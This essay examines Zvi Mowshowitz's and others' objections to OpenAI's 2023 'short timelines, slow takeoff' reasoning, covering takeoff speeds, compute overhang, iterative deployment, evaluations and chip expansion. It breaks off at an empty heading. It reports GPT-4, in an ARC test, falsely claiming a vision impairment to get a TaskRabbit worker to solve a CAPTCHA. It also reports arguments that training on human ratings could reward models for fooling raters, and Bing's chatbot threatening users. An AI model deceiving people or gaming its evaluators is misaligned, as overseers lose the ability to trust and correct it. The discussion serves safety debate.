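# Zvi Mowshowitz's objections to OpenAI's "short timelines, slow takeoff" safety argument

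## What OpenAI's February 2023 statement argued

On February 24, 2023, OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a plan by its chief executive, Sam Altman, for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman reported that many people at the company thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He also wrote that OpenAI should release increasingly strong systems along the way to learn how to handle them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, replied within about a week and returned to the argument in 2024 and 2025.

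ChatGPT was then three months old. *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT 'breaks capitalism'* (Bove, 2023) reported that it had reached a million users in as little as five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had just released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, and people were still sharing the odd conversations they had had with it under the name Sydney. Mowshowitz had begun his weekly posts on AI only that month. His reply came in the second, *AI #2*, which also covered OpenAI's opening of ChatGPT to outside software developers at a price 90% lower than before. Some critics had already attacked OpenAI for seeming to give safety a low priority. The blogger Scott Alexander counted himself among them in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, his response to the plan that same week.

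### Timelines, takeoff and overhang

Altman's argument uses terms that AI safety researchers had developed over about a decade. *Timelines* are estimates of how long it will take to build the first AGI, and short timelines mean it will happen soon. *Takeoff* is the transition from that first AGI to much more powerful successors. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, says the classic measure of takeoff speed is the time from AGI to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), though she adds that both terms are slippery. A slow, or soft, takeoff lasts years, and people can still observe and steer it. A fast, or hard, takeoff happens too quickly for people to respond. Mowshowitz uses the term only for a takeoff of days or less. Altman gave no figures for timelines or takeoff speed.

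It is easy to run the two together, since both are about AI progress being quick or not. But a date for AGI does not settle how fast things move afterwards. Cotra suspects that many of the people who worry least about catastrophe today expect AGI very soon and also expect it to take a very long time to transform the physical world. They have short timelines and a slow takeoff. Someone else could expect AGI in forty years and superintelligence a week later. So there are four combinations:

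| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | AGI arrives within a few years, and its successors then improve over further years, while people watch and correct them. | AGI arrives within a few years and far outstrips people almost at once, when safety research has had little time either before or after. |
| **Long timelines** | AGI arrives decades from now and improves over years, so that people have time both before and after. | AGI arrives decades from now, after long preparation, and then leaves almost no time to use what people have learned. |

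A *compute overhang* is computing power that is available but not yet used for AI, so capabilities could jump once someone uses it. Suppose that by the time someone works out how to build the first AGI, the world's data centres already hold a hundred times the computing power needed to train and run it. The developer or a rival could then run a hundred copies, or train something far larger, without first building a chip factory. If the first AGI instead takes nearly all the computing power that anyone can gather, a big further improvement from hardware has to wait until more hardware is made.

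### The argument in five steps

The passage that ties these ideas together is short, and it stands in a note to the introduction. Altman first observed there that AGI could come soon or late and that takeoff could be slow or fast. He then wrote that many at OpenAI regarded short timelines with slow takeoff as "the safest quadrant in this two-by-two matrix", and packed the reasons into the rest of the sentence. Unpacked, they run like this:

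1. Shorter timelines make coordination easier.
2. Shorter timelines leave less of a compute overhang.
3. With less of an overhang, takeoff is more likely to be slow.
4. A slower takeoff gives people more time to work out empirically how to solve the safety problem, and more time to adapt.
5. So the safest combination is short timelines and slow takeoff.

Altman gave no reason for the first step, but a remark in the same note points to a possible one. In a list of ways the world had been luckier than OpenAI once expected, he wrote that AGI seems likely to need huge amounts of computing power, "and thus the world will know who is working on it". A few large, identifiable developers should find it easier to reach an agreement than many small ones would, and governments should find them easier to watch. On that reading, it is better for AGI to arrive while it is still expensive, before cheaper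 chips let many more groups build it. This is an inference from a nearby remark, and the coordination claim could rest on other grounds.

The second and third steps form a chain, and they are what connects the date of AGI to the speed of what follows. The most natural way to understand them is by imagining a delay. If researchers stopped work on AGI for ten years while chipmakers carried on, the machines at the end of the decade would be much faster and cheaper, and there would be many more of them. Whoever resumed the work would have a large stock of hardware to expand into. If AGI comes early, on the other hand, its developers are already straining at the limits of what they can buy, and the hardware itself holds back the pace of improvement. (Other writers, and later Mowshowitz too, dispute this part of the argument.)

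The fourth step turns from computing power to people. The safety problem here is largely *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The word "empirically" matters because Altman expected researchers to make progress more by building systems, seeing how they go wrong and fixing them than by working out a full solution in advance. That approach requires a period when powerful systems exist but are still under human control, which a slow takeoff provides. Adaptation also takes time, because laws, jobs and institutions change slowly.

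The two halves of the conclusion therefore rest on different steps. A slow takeoff is good because of step 4, which would hold whenever AGI arrived. Short timelines are good partly because of coordination and partly because they are supposed to lead to a slow takeoff. If the overhang argument failed, a slow takeoff would still be worth having, but coordination would be the passage's only remaining reason for wanting AGI sooner.

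The wording is also more tentative than a numbered list makes it look. Altman wrote "many of us", so he was not claiming to speak for everyone at the company. He wrote that shorter timelines "seem" better for coordination and "more likely" to lead to a slower takeoff.

### The separate case for releasing systems

Most of the plan is about what OpenAI should do with the systems it builds before AGI. OpenAI would release them one after another and learn from each, an approach usually called *iterative deployment*. Altman called it "continuous deployment" in 2023 but has since used the common term. Windows Central's *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"* quotes him as saying "we believe in iterative deployment".

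The argument starts from a danger that Altman called "one shot to get it right" scenarios. A developer might work in secret until its system is powerful enough to do irreversible harm, and only then release it. Nobody would have run anything like it before, and if the developer had misjudged something, there might be no second attempt. Releasing weaker versions first is meant to let people learn over many attempts, making mistakes they can survive.

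Two groups are supposed to do this learning, and the first is the developers. Altman wanted "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" because, he said, most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning in a vacuum was very difficult. He gave examples from OpenAI's own history. Its founders had not expected scale (bigger models, more computing power) to matter as much as it did, and when they realised this, they found that a nonprofit could not raise enough money and changed the company's structure. They had also thought at first that they should release everything openly, but later decided this was a mistake.

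Altman wrote that a gradual transition also helps everyone else. It lets the public and policymakers see what is happening and experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves. It also gives them time to adapt the economy, put regulation in place, and figure out what they want while the stakes are still fairly low. He also argued for release more generally, because wide access would bring more research, more new ideas and less concentrated power.

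Altman also rejected the idea that safety and capabilities are separate kinds of work, and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. As an example of progress, he cited the path from the first version of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, which follow a user's instructions much better. OpenAI planned to use AI in the near term to help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models and monitor complex systems, and later to help find new alignment techniques. But Altman said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to rise.

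Both arguments favour gradual change, but of different kinds. In the case for deployment, "gradual" refers mainly to how a company releases its products on the way to AGI, while a slow takeoff is about how quickly AI improves once AGI exists. Either argument could fail without the other. If building AGI sooner does nothing to slow the takeoff, step-by-step release might still be the best way to prepare for AGI, whenever it arrives. If early AGI with a slow takeoff is safest but public release teaches developers little about the systems that matter most, the ranking of the four quadrants would still hold, and a company could accept it yet still study its models in-house and release very few of them. The arguments connect at step 4, because a slow takeoff is only useful to people who learn something from it, and release is OpenAI's main proposal for how to learn.

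### The qualifications

Altman hedged both arguments, in places heavily. His most important hedge concerned takeoff. He wrote that an AGI capable of speeding up its own development could bring about major changes in a surprisingly short time, and that OpenAI expected the final stages to go "pretty quickly" even after a slow start. OpenAI was therefore predicting a fast ending, which is a stronger claim than saying one is possible, and the slow takeoff it had in mind was slow only at the start.

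Altman also said that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". Slowing down might be necessary to give society time to adapt, even if solving the technical alignment problem did not require it. So a preference for short timelines did not mean going at full speed throughout. He pointed out that OpenAI's charter already had a clause about helping other organisations with safety, instead of racing them, late in the development of AGI.

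OpenAI also set conditions on deployment. It was becoming more cautious about creating and releasing models as they got closer to AGI, and Altman expected to need more caution than many users would like. Some people in the field consider the risks of AGI fictitious. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be delighted if they were right but would act as though the risks were existential, meaning they threatened humanity's survival or its whole future. He added that the balance of benefit and harm from deployment could shift at some point, whether through help to malicious actors, social and economic disruption, or the acceleration of an unsafe race, and that OpenAI would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". He did not say how large any of these harms would have to be, or who would decide.

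Altman thought it important that companies like his submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. He wrote that at some later point it "may be important" to get outside review before training a system, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast the computing power behind new models grows. He also favoured public standards for when to stop a training run, when a model is safe to release and when to withdraw one already in use, and he wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain size.

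Altman cited a cap on investors' returns and a nonprofit with power to override commercial interests as protections against OpenAI releasing something catastrophic to make money. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI added a notice that the page's information about the company's structure is out of date, as shown in the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*.

### What Altman said before and afterwards

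Altman had already described the two-by-two in mid-January, in an on-stage interview with the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC. (The video's description, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted on January 18 as *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part two (OpenAI)* (2023), dates the conversation to "late last week".) When the interviewer asked how far away AGI was, he said the transition would be blurrier and more gradual than people think, then set out the matrix. According to *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023), an automatic transcript, he called "the short timeline slow takeoff" the safest world and the one he most hoped for. He also said he thought it was the world "we're heading to", a prediction that the note in the February text does not repeat. His answer did not include the reasoning about coordination or overhang.

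Earlier in the same conversation, Altman argued for gradual release when asked why ChatGPT had surprised people so much. He said the most responsible way to introduce the technology was "very gradually", so that institutions and policymakers could get a feel for it early, "rather than drop a super powerful AGI in the world all at once". He described ChatGPT as a very weak and imperfect system that OpenAI would improve in several small steps. He also said the bad case is "lights out for all of us", which Fortune quoted in the headline of Bove (2023), *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both ...*.

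Altman's forecast has since moved toward a fast takeoff. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in early 2025, he called a fast takeoff "more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago", as Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA* reports. Later that year, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). By February 2026 he expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought" and called the prospect stressful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. On November 30, 2026, he called for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which could loosen as confidence in safety measures grew. He still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

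## The March 2023 commentary: three objections to learning by release

Mowshowitz's reply to the plan, in a part of *AI #2* headed "Sam Altman and OpenAI Philosophy Watch", is mostly about releasing systems and does not rebut "short timelines, slow takeoff". He gave takeoff one approving sentence, calling Altman's remarks on self-improving AI and preference for a slow takeoff "fine talk". He quoted the plan's introduction without the note on the four quadrants, and he did not discuss coordination or the compute overhang.

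Mowshowitz also praised Altman's promise to act as though the risks were existential, and he was glad that OpenAI had given up its early intention to share everything. Overall, he wrote, the statement "exceeded my expectations". He was not afraid of ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot or GPT-4, which OpenAI was about to launch. His complaint was about what a policy of building, releasing and learning would lead to once the systems were much stronger.

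Mowshowitz shared Altman's fear of having only one shot at AGI, but he doubted that releasing weaker systems first was the way to avoid it. He stated each of his three reasons in only a sentence or two, and most of the thinking behind them is in his posts from the weeks before and after.

### Release speeds up the race

When a product succeeds, rivals learn what customers want and investors learn where to put their money. The rivals rush out their own versions, the first company rushes to stay ahead, and AGI arrives sooner, built by people with less time to be careful. In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz thought this had just happened. Microsoft had released its Bing chatbot two and a half months after ChatGPT appeared, and he considered it nowhere near ready. He thought the most likely explanation was a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that Microsoft was so determined to launch before Google that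 it had skipped the slow process of training the model on people's ratings of its answers.

Speed matters so much to Mowshowitz partly because, as he wrote in *AI #1*, he expected a hard takeoff after AGI if there was one at all. He thought even a soft takeoff, which he defined as economic growth of at least 10%, would require people to solve "impossible-level problems" for a good outcome. On that view, nearly all the preparation has to happen before AGI exists, and a release that brings AGI forward leaves less time for it. He wrote in the same post that faster progress in AI capabilities makes a solution to alignment less likely, and that a race between several groups makes it less likely still.

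Alexander called this "burning timeline" and estimated how much time had been lost. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043. After recent advances they expected it in 2031, which cut the time left for alignment research from twenty years to eight. He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. A forecast can also change because people learn that an event was always closer than they thought, and OpenAI is responsible only for the part of the change that comes from bringing superintelligence closer.

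OpenAI did consider acceleration before it launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. In the safety report released with the model, which Mowshowitz quoted at length in *AI #4*, OpenAI wrote that "acceleration risk" was one reason it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before the launch. It had also recruited forecasters to predict how different ways of launching the model would affect the pace of the field. They thought that either a further six months' delay or quieter publicity would reduce acceleration. OpenAI launched without the extra delay, and it doubted that quieter publicity does much when a model has new abilities that anyone can use.

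Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had asked, but mocked what it did with the answer. The six months are evidence that OpenAI gave some weight to acceleration, although it had other reasons for them and did not say how much this one mattered. The forecasts support his basic claim that releases speed things up, but the passage he quoted gives no figure for how much.

A more ambitious reply is that the acceleration is real but worth it. Alexander set out a version that he guessed people at OpenAI might believe, in which careful developers should go fast now and slow down later. Suppose they are two years ahead of the careless ones and can use up that lead by slowing down whenever they like. Slowing down now would give alignment researchers two more years with chatbots, while waiting until just before dangerous systems arrive would give them two more years with something much closer to the real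 problem.

Alexander answered that leads do not last. Within months of OpenAI's advances in language models, he wrote, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable models, and small startups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. This seriously weakens the plan of saving up a lead. It also somewhat weakens the acceleration objection, because rivals that close behind might have released similar products soon anyway. In that case, OpenAI brought AGI forward by months rather than years. However, a Bloomberg commentary that Mowshowitz quoted said Microsoft's challenge had pushed Google to release technology it would normally have kept to itself.

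This is more an objection to the pace of release than to learning from it, since a company could agree with everything Altman wrote about feedback and still move at a third of OpenAI's speed. Alexander pointed out that Altman's reasoning calls for a slower schedule, in which a company releases a system, waits until society has adapted and researchers have learned what they can from it, and only then releases the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch Bing's chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months.

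### What weak systems can teach

Mowshowitz also argued that developers who learn from release will pick safety methods that work on today's systems, and that most of these will fail on much stronger ones. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training adjusts the model to produce answers that score well. This tends to remove only the faults that raters notice, which is tolerable while they can spot most of what is wrong. But once a model can write a false answer that nobody can tell from a true one, the same training rewards it for doing so. Mowshowitz expected a sufficiently advanced system to learn what fools people into giving high scores, beginning with convincing fabrications.

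Such methods do work for now. Mowshowitz thought that cutting the rate at which chatbots make things up from 20% to 2% was "super doable". He suggested hiring people to check the answers, punishing fabrications harshly and giving generous partial credit for "I don't know". But he thought these techniques would be useless against a dangerous system. A company might therefore watch its error rate fall tenfold over several releases and wrongly conclude from this excellent data that its techniques would work on such a system too. His general reason, given in *AI #3*, was that a smart enough AI could appear to play the helpful assistant while optimising for something else, so the link people now see between how a model behaves and what it will do later need not hold.

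The obvious reply is that most engineering became safe in roughly the way Altman describes, as people built things, saw them break, and found out why. Anthropic, a rival developer whose founders had left OpenAI, made this case for AI on March 8, 2023, in a statement that *AI #4* covers in detail. Anthropic argued that researchers rarely make fast progress without close contact with whatever they are studying. Some serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers who used only small ones could not test them. Mowshowitz called empiricism great where it is available, but he worried about a failure that would leave nobody alive to investigate it, as investigators can after an air crash.

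Mowshowitz did give some ground here. Anthropic said that its work on human feedback had been useful because it led to more promising techniques, and he found this reasonable as long as the researchers understood that human feedback itself would not work when it counted. If a method that will eventually fail can still lead to a better one, then being "doomed to fail" does not make everything learned from it useless. Altman was also counting on more than human raters, since OpenAI planned to have AI help people check the work of more complex models. In *AI #2* Mowshowitz gave OpenAI's alignment plans "essentially no chance of working when it counts", but he did not explain there why AI help with checking would fail.

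Weak systems can also frighten people, which may be useful. Bing's chatbot insisted to one user that the year was 2022, threatened others and told a New York Times reporter that it was in love. Microsoft then limited users to five messages in a conversation and fifty a day. Mowshowitz thought this could be the perfect time for such an alarm, because the system was unsettling enough for ordinary people to notice, too weak to do much damage, and easy to shut down. In April 2023 he also welcomed people's attempts to turn GPT-4 into an autonomous agent. He wanted whatever could go wrong to go wrong early, while the damage would be limited, which is very close to Altman's own argument.

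He was less sure that people would learn the right lesson, since companies might respond to Bing with superficial precautions that hid later warnings. *AI #1* also includes a caution from the alignment researcher John Wentworth that a language model can produce a threatening sentence without planning to hurt anyone. If so, Bing's outbursts are poor evidence about a system that does pursue its own goals.

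### The release nobody recognises

Mowshowitz's remaining objection is that learning by release, Altman's remedy for the risk of having only one shot, could lead OpenAI to take that shot without knowing it. As OpenAI keeps releasing stronger systems and giving them access to the internet, he argued, one will eventually be able to do irreversible harm if the safety methods fail. He saw a very good chance that the developer would not realise this right away, and he expected the methods to stop working at exactly that point.

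This objection does not have to depend on a sudden jump in ability, though it sounds as if it does, especially from someone who expected a hard takeoff. If workers load a bridge one kilogram at a time, it still gives way at some particular kilogram, and they may not know which.

What gradual progress does offer is more chances to notice. Suppose that five successive releases each go wrong in some limited way before a sixth that could do unlimited harm, and that people have an even chance of catching the problem each time. They will miss it all five times about 3% of the time. With only one such release between harmless and catastrophic, they will miss it half the time. But the 3% assumes that each release is a fresh chance. If the same blind spot hides the problem every time, five releases are no better than one. Training on human ratings could create just such a blind spot, because it leaves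 in place whatever the raters cannot see. So poor detection is enough for the objection to work, provided that the same weakness runs through all the checks. If the checks are good, or at least fail for different reasons, Mowshowitz needs a jump as well. (Altman is in no position to rule one out, since he expected the final stages to go quickly.)

Bing's launch suggests that companies were not very good at detecting problems in early 2023. Microsoft had apparently been testing a prototype of the chatbot in other markets for a year, and a November 2022 report on Microsoft's site described it arguing with a user about whether Elon Musk ran Twitter. In Mowshowitz's words, Microsoft "simply failed to notice problems". The small-scale trial had produced the kind of warning Altman wanted from such trials, but the warning did not affect the launch.

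The tests on GPT-4 were more serious. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to see whether it could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC connected it to a program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle for keeping bots out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources by itself.

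Mowshowitz thought "probably" was nowhere near good enough for a release. He also objected that ARC could not train the model further, which he was sure somebody would later try to do, and that it never had the version OpenAI launched. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the limits ARC had found. OpenAI made these ordinary improvements, without any sudden leap, after ARC had finished testing.

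Mowshowitz was still very pleased that OpenAI had run the tests. He agreed with Paul Christiano of ARC that they were practice in building the ability to evaluate models. This is probably Altman's best answer to the objection, because detection is a skill that people can improve by practicing on systems that turn out to be harmless. It doesn't settle whether the testers improve as fast as the models do.

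### Review before training or before release

Altman wanted outside audits before release to start now, and outside review before training to come only later, if at all. Mowshowitz thought this got the priorities dangerously wrong. He wrote in *AI #2* that review before training could work if outsiders can stop a training run and the company listens to them. But if the company trains first and the result is a dangerous AGI, asking people to try it out already gives it a way to affect the world, and it is very probably too late.

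This claim depends on more assumptions than any other in his commentary. The system must be so capable that it can do harm just by talking to its examiners, and nobody can have examined a slightly weaker one first. If abilities rise in small steps, the first model that deserves to fail a safety test will probably be much less capable than that. *AI #4* also quotes Wentworth's more modest case for acting early. Developers already give models some access to the internet during training, so a model might do harm before any final test. He wanted developers to start withholding models at a level of capability slightly below the one at which they become dangerous.

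Before training, reviewers have no model to examine, so they would have to rely on the planned computing power and on forecasts of what it will produce. OpenAI reported that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, and Mowshowitz called its emphasis on predictable methods a good sign. But he noticed that the forecasts seemed to work only for problems that a model could already solve some of the time. They would miss abilities that first appear in the larger model, the kind reviewers would most want to know about.

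### Whether the company could stop

All of this assumes that a company that saw the danger would act on it, which Mowshowitz also doubted. He thought a company whose philosophy, habits and business model all depended on release would find it very hard to stop when the time came. Every release brings in customers who expect another. Snapchat, Instacart and Shopify were among the first companies to build on ChatGPT, and OpenAI would have to disappoint them over a danger that might not yet have hurt anybody.

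Altman had promised to change course if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. Alexander compared this to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil says all the right things about climate change and promises to do whatever environmentalists ask once it "starts to be a real threat". Until then it will carry on as an ordinary oil company. An environmentalist might wonder whether the threat will become real at a single, easily noticed moment, and whether that moment has already passed. They might also worry that the company's profits will bias it towards waiting for a final proof that never comes. Mowshowitz quoted the comparison at length and called it "fully compatible" with his own view.

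Alexander admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because every half degree of warming does some harm, whereas GPT-3 had not hurt anyone. An AI company therefore has a better excuse for waiting than an oil company does, so he found the promise more believable from OpenAI. But the same difference makes the promise harder to keep, because the company has to recognise when it has reached the point at which it planned to change its behaviour.

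Alexander therefore wanted OpenAI to settle the trigger in advance. The charter's clause on helping a safety-conscious rival instead of racing it already gave a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. He asked who would estimate that chance, and which projects counted as safety-conscious. A firmer commitment would be like an oil company legally binding itself to change its practices when warming passes 1.5 degrees.

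The GPT-4 delay shows that OpenAI could hold back a valuable model for six months when it wanted to. It did so while it was ahead of its rivals, which is when a company loses least by waiting. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the written safeguards, saying that charters and profit limits "have a way of changing, including at OpenAI".

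## Does building AGI sooner make takeoff slower?

Mowshowitz wrote about the compute overhang in February 2024, when news broke of Altman's plan to expand the world's supply of AI chips. By then, other writers had been arguing for a year about whether an early AGI would improve more slowly than a late one. The answer depends largely on what people do with the extra time if AGI comes later.

### What a delay does to the hardware

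To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose that the first AGI takes as much computing power as $10 billion buys today, and that nobody can raise more than that for a single training run. Developers who build it today will use all the computing power they can afford. Now suppose that AI research halts for five years while chipmakers carry on, and that computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years. When research resumes, $10 billion will buy four times as much. The same AGI will then cost $2.5 billion, and its developers can immediately follow it with a system trained with four times the computing power.

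Assuming faster growth gives far bigger jumps. If hardware improves fourfold every year, training methods improve just as quickly, and the largest budget doubles annually, a three-year halt allows a jump of 64 × 64 × 8, or about 33,000 times. But that calculation assumes that everything except the training runs continues at full speed.

By the same arithmetic, building AGI sooner can also make takeoff faster. Suppose someone finds a method that produces AGI for $100 million when a large company could spend $10 billion. The developer, or a rival who copies the method, can then scale it up a hundredfold. If AGI arrives only after spending has reached its limit, there is almost no room left to scale.

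| Illustrative case | Cost of the first AGI | Most that anyone could spend | Room to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives early, while spending is low | $100 million | $10 billion | 100 times |
| AGI arrives later, with spending at its limit | $10 billion | $10 billion | Almost none |
| Research halts for five years at that limit, then resumes | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | 4 times |

When Altman published his plan, there was still plenty of hardware that AI developers weren't using. Just before ChatGPT's release, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and their factories could easily switch to new designs. An AGI built in 2023 would have had a lot of hardware to expand into. The overhang argument therefore supports building AGI once developers have caught up with the available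 hardware, which may be well after the earliest possible date. A commenter on the 2023 essay *Are short timelines actually bad?* observed that the argument supports faster progress only when it comes from greater spending. Someone could accept the argument and still want AI companies to publish fewer of their methods.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander reconstructed a version of the argument in which finding better methods early slows takeoff. If researchers have already found most of the good methods by the time AI is somewhat smarter than people, further progress depends mainly on building bigger computers, which takes time and is hard to hide. If they have neglected that research, an AI with an IQ of 200 (his figure) could find the easy improvements itself and reach 1,000 before anyone noticed. But better methods also let developers build AGI on less hardware, as in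 the $100 million case, so while more research now would leave fewer improvements for an AGI to discover, it might also leave more idle hardware to run them on.

### Halting and slowing down

AGI could come late without a halt and restart. Progress might be slower throughout, perhaps because good ideas are hard to find, while developers kept using whatever chips they could get. If everything, including chipmaking, moved at half the speed, AGI would come later and takeoff would last twice as long. A legal cap on the size of training runs is more like a halt, because chips would keep improving while the cap held. Altman's phrase "shorter timelines" does not distinguish between these cases, and the overhang argument is much stronger for some than for others.

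Even after a real halt, there might be less hardware available than the five-year example assumes. Orders from AI developers help to pay for new chip designs and factories. If those developers stopped training new models, chipmakers would expect fewer sales and invest less, and fewer people would enter the field. Defenders of the overhang argument reply that people would still buy chips to run existing models and play video games. They add that any politically realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs and let other AI research continue. Their reply seems right to me for a narrow pause, but it doesn't apply well to a broad one.

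How quickly developers could use the spare hardware also matters. Suppose that takeoff would have lasted two years without a halt, and that after a five-year halt developers need eighteen months to build the data centres and get much larger training runs to work. The overhang then shortens takeoff by six months, while the halt has added five years of preparation. The halt would do more harm than good only if losing those six months mattered more than gaining the five years.

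### Years before takeoff and years during it

The argument's defenders see building AGI sooner as a trade, not simply the loss suggested by Alexander's phrase "burning timeline." If doing so removes five years before takeoff and adds one during it, the trade is worthwhile only when that one year is worth more than the five. If there is only a 50% chance of gaining the extra year, that year has to be worth more than ten years before takeoff. A long wait followed by an equally slow takeoff would be better still, so the case for building AGI sooner depends on it making a slow takeoff more likely.

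Defenders value the later year so highly for several reasons. Researchers could experiment on systems with the abilities that worry them, and use those systems to help with the work. Alexander gave the example of an alignment researcher in the 1970s, who would have learned nothing useful from studying industrial robot arms. Governments also tend to regulate in response to problems they can see, and they need time to draft and approve rules. If an AI did something frightening five years before the real danger, governments might manage a useful response, but five months might not be enough.

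However, some work doesn't need strong systems. *Are short timelines actually bad?* gives the example of transparency research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. At the time, researchers were doing much of it on models small enough to run on a laptop. Research also builds on earlier results, so many researchers working for one year can't necessarily do what a smaller group could do in five. The essay tentatively agrees with Altman about the safest quadrant but still favours slowing down, on the grounds that takeoff has already begun. One reader preferred the opposite quadrant, long timelines with a fast takeoff, arguing that a slow takeoff gives companies longer to compete and more reason to deploy unsafe models.

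Alexander doubted that giving up early years for a slower takeoff would be worthwhile. The alignment researchers he had talked to were already busy with existing models and would have preferred to understand those before the next generation came out. One told him that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The plan also needs companies to become more careful as the stakes rise, and governments to respond sensibly to a crisis. If they don't, the early years will have been lost without any benefit.

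Before publishing, Altman sent a draft to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, who raised a similar objection. He wrote that capabilities had traditionally been far ahead of alignment, and that even if work on capabilities stopped that day, alignment researchers would need many years to catch up. Soares also expected sharp changes that had little to do with how gradually a company released its products, and he suspected that the case for releasing weak systems was a rationalisation for the enjoyable work of making AI more capable.

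In the draft, Altman wrote that releasing weaker systems would "avoid" having only one shot. In the published plan, he changed "avoid" to "minimize" and added the sentence about raising the ratio of safety progress to capability progress. Soares thought such edits allowed for more views, sometimes including his own, but did not show that Altman had changed his mind about the main disagreements.

Soares's objection is hard to reconcile with one of Mowshowitz's. If most of what developers learn from weak systems fails on strong ones, as Mowshowitz argued in 2023, then years spent with only weak systems are less valuable too. Theory and transparency research may be an exception, since they do not depend on a weak model continuing to behave well. Mowshowitz can also avoid the conflict because he expected any takeoff after AGI to be over in days. On that forecast, building AGI sooner would give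 up the five years without gaining the extra year of takeoff.

### The chip plan

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Altman wanted to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion to produce more AI chips. OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would build the chip factories together, according to Fortune (2024). Altman was already talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates. The higher figure was 13 times the value of all chips sold worldwide in 2023, according to a second Fortune article (2024).

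Altman's argument from the year before relied on chips being scarce after the first AGI. Someone worried about an overhang would not want to expand the chip supply enormously, and Mowshowitz concluded that Altman's plan to do so invalidated "the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy". He allowed for some misunderstanding of the reported figures, but thought Altman could not credibly raise investment in hardware by orders of magnitude and also give the overhang as a reason to hurry. If Altman did both, Mowshowitz wrote, "we won't believe you". He also thought the United States would be "utterly insane" to let the chip factories go to the Emirates.

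The journalist Garrison Lovely made the same complaint about the overhang, and calculated that even 1% of $7 trillion would nearly double annual spending on chipmaking equipment. Some people who replied to him defended the plan. One argued that chips which go straight from the factory into AI data centres are never idle, so they do not create an overhang. This is correct on the usual definition, but the new chips could still speed up takeoff. New factories take years to build. If AGI arrived before they opened, their chips would start to appear during takeoff and speed up the period that Altman wanted to stretch out. If they opened first, AGI would probably come sooner, and its developers could still expand faster than with fewer factories.

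Another reply suggested that having its own chips would give OpenAI a bigger lead, which it could use to be careful later. That would require OpenAI to keep the chips from its rivals, but the reported aim was to increase the world's supply. Others suggested that someone who expects AI to do a great deal of good for people alive today might accept more risk to get it sooner. This could explain why Altman wanted the factories, but it is a different argument from the one he had published.

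Altman's chip plan is evidence that he did not believe the overhang argument, had changed his mind about it, or cared more about something else. People who had trusted OpenAI partly because of that argument had good reason to trust it less. But the plan does not show that the argument is wrong, because whether a delay would make takeoff faster depends on hardware, training methods and how developers behave.

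"Entire" is also too strong. Altman had given coordination as a separate reason for short timelines, and his case for releasing systems gradually did not depend on chips being scarce. But his public answer to critics did not help his case. He told them they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write newsletters about why it would go wrong, and did not mention the overhang.

OpenAI's later expansion has been mainly in data centres. In June 2026, *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) described a shift from building computing capacity to renting it. By August the company had leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank business (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). It was also spending $30 billion on a 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30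 billion*). At a New Mexico site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that by late 2028 the site will hold the equivalent of about 5.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Altman wrote in 2025 that takeoff had started, so by his own account all this hardware is arriving during takeoff.

### Pace and coordination in 2026

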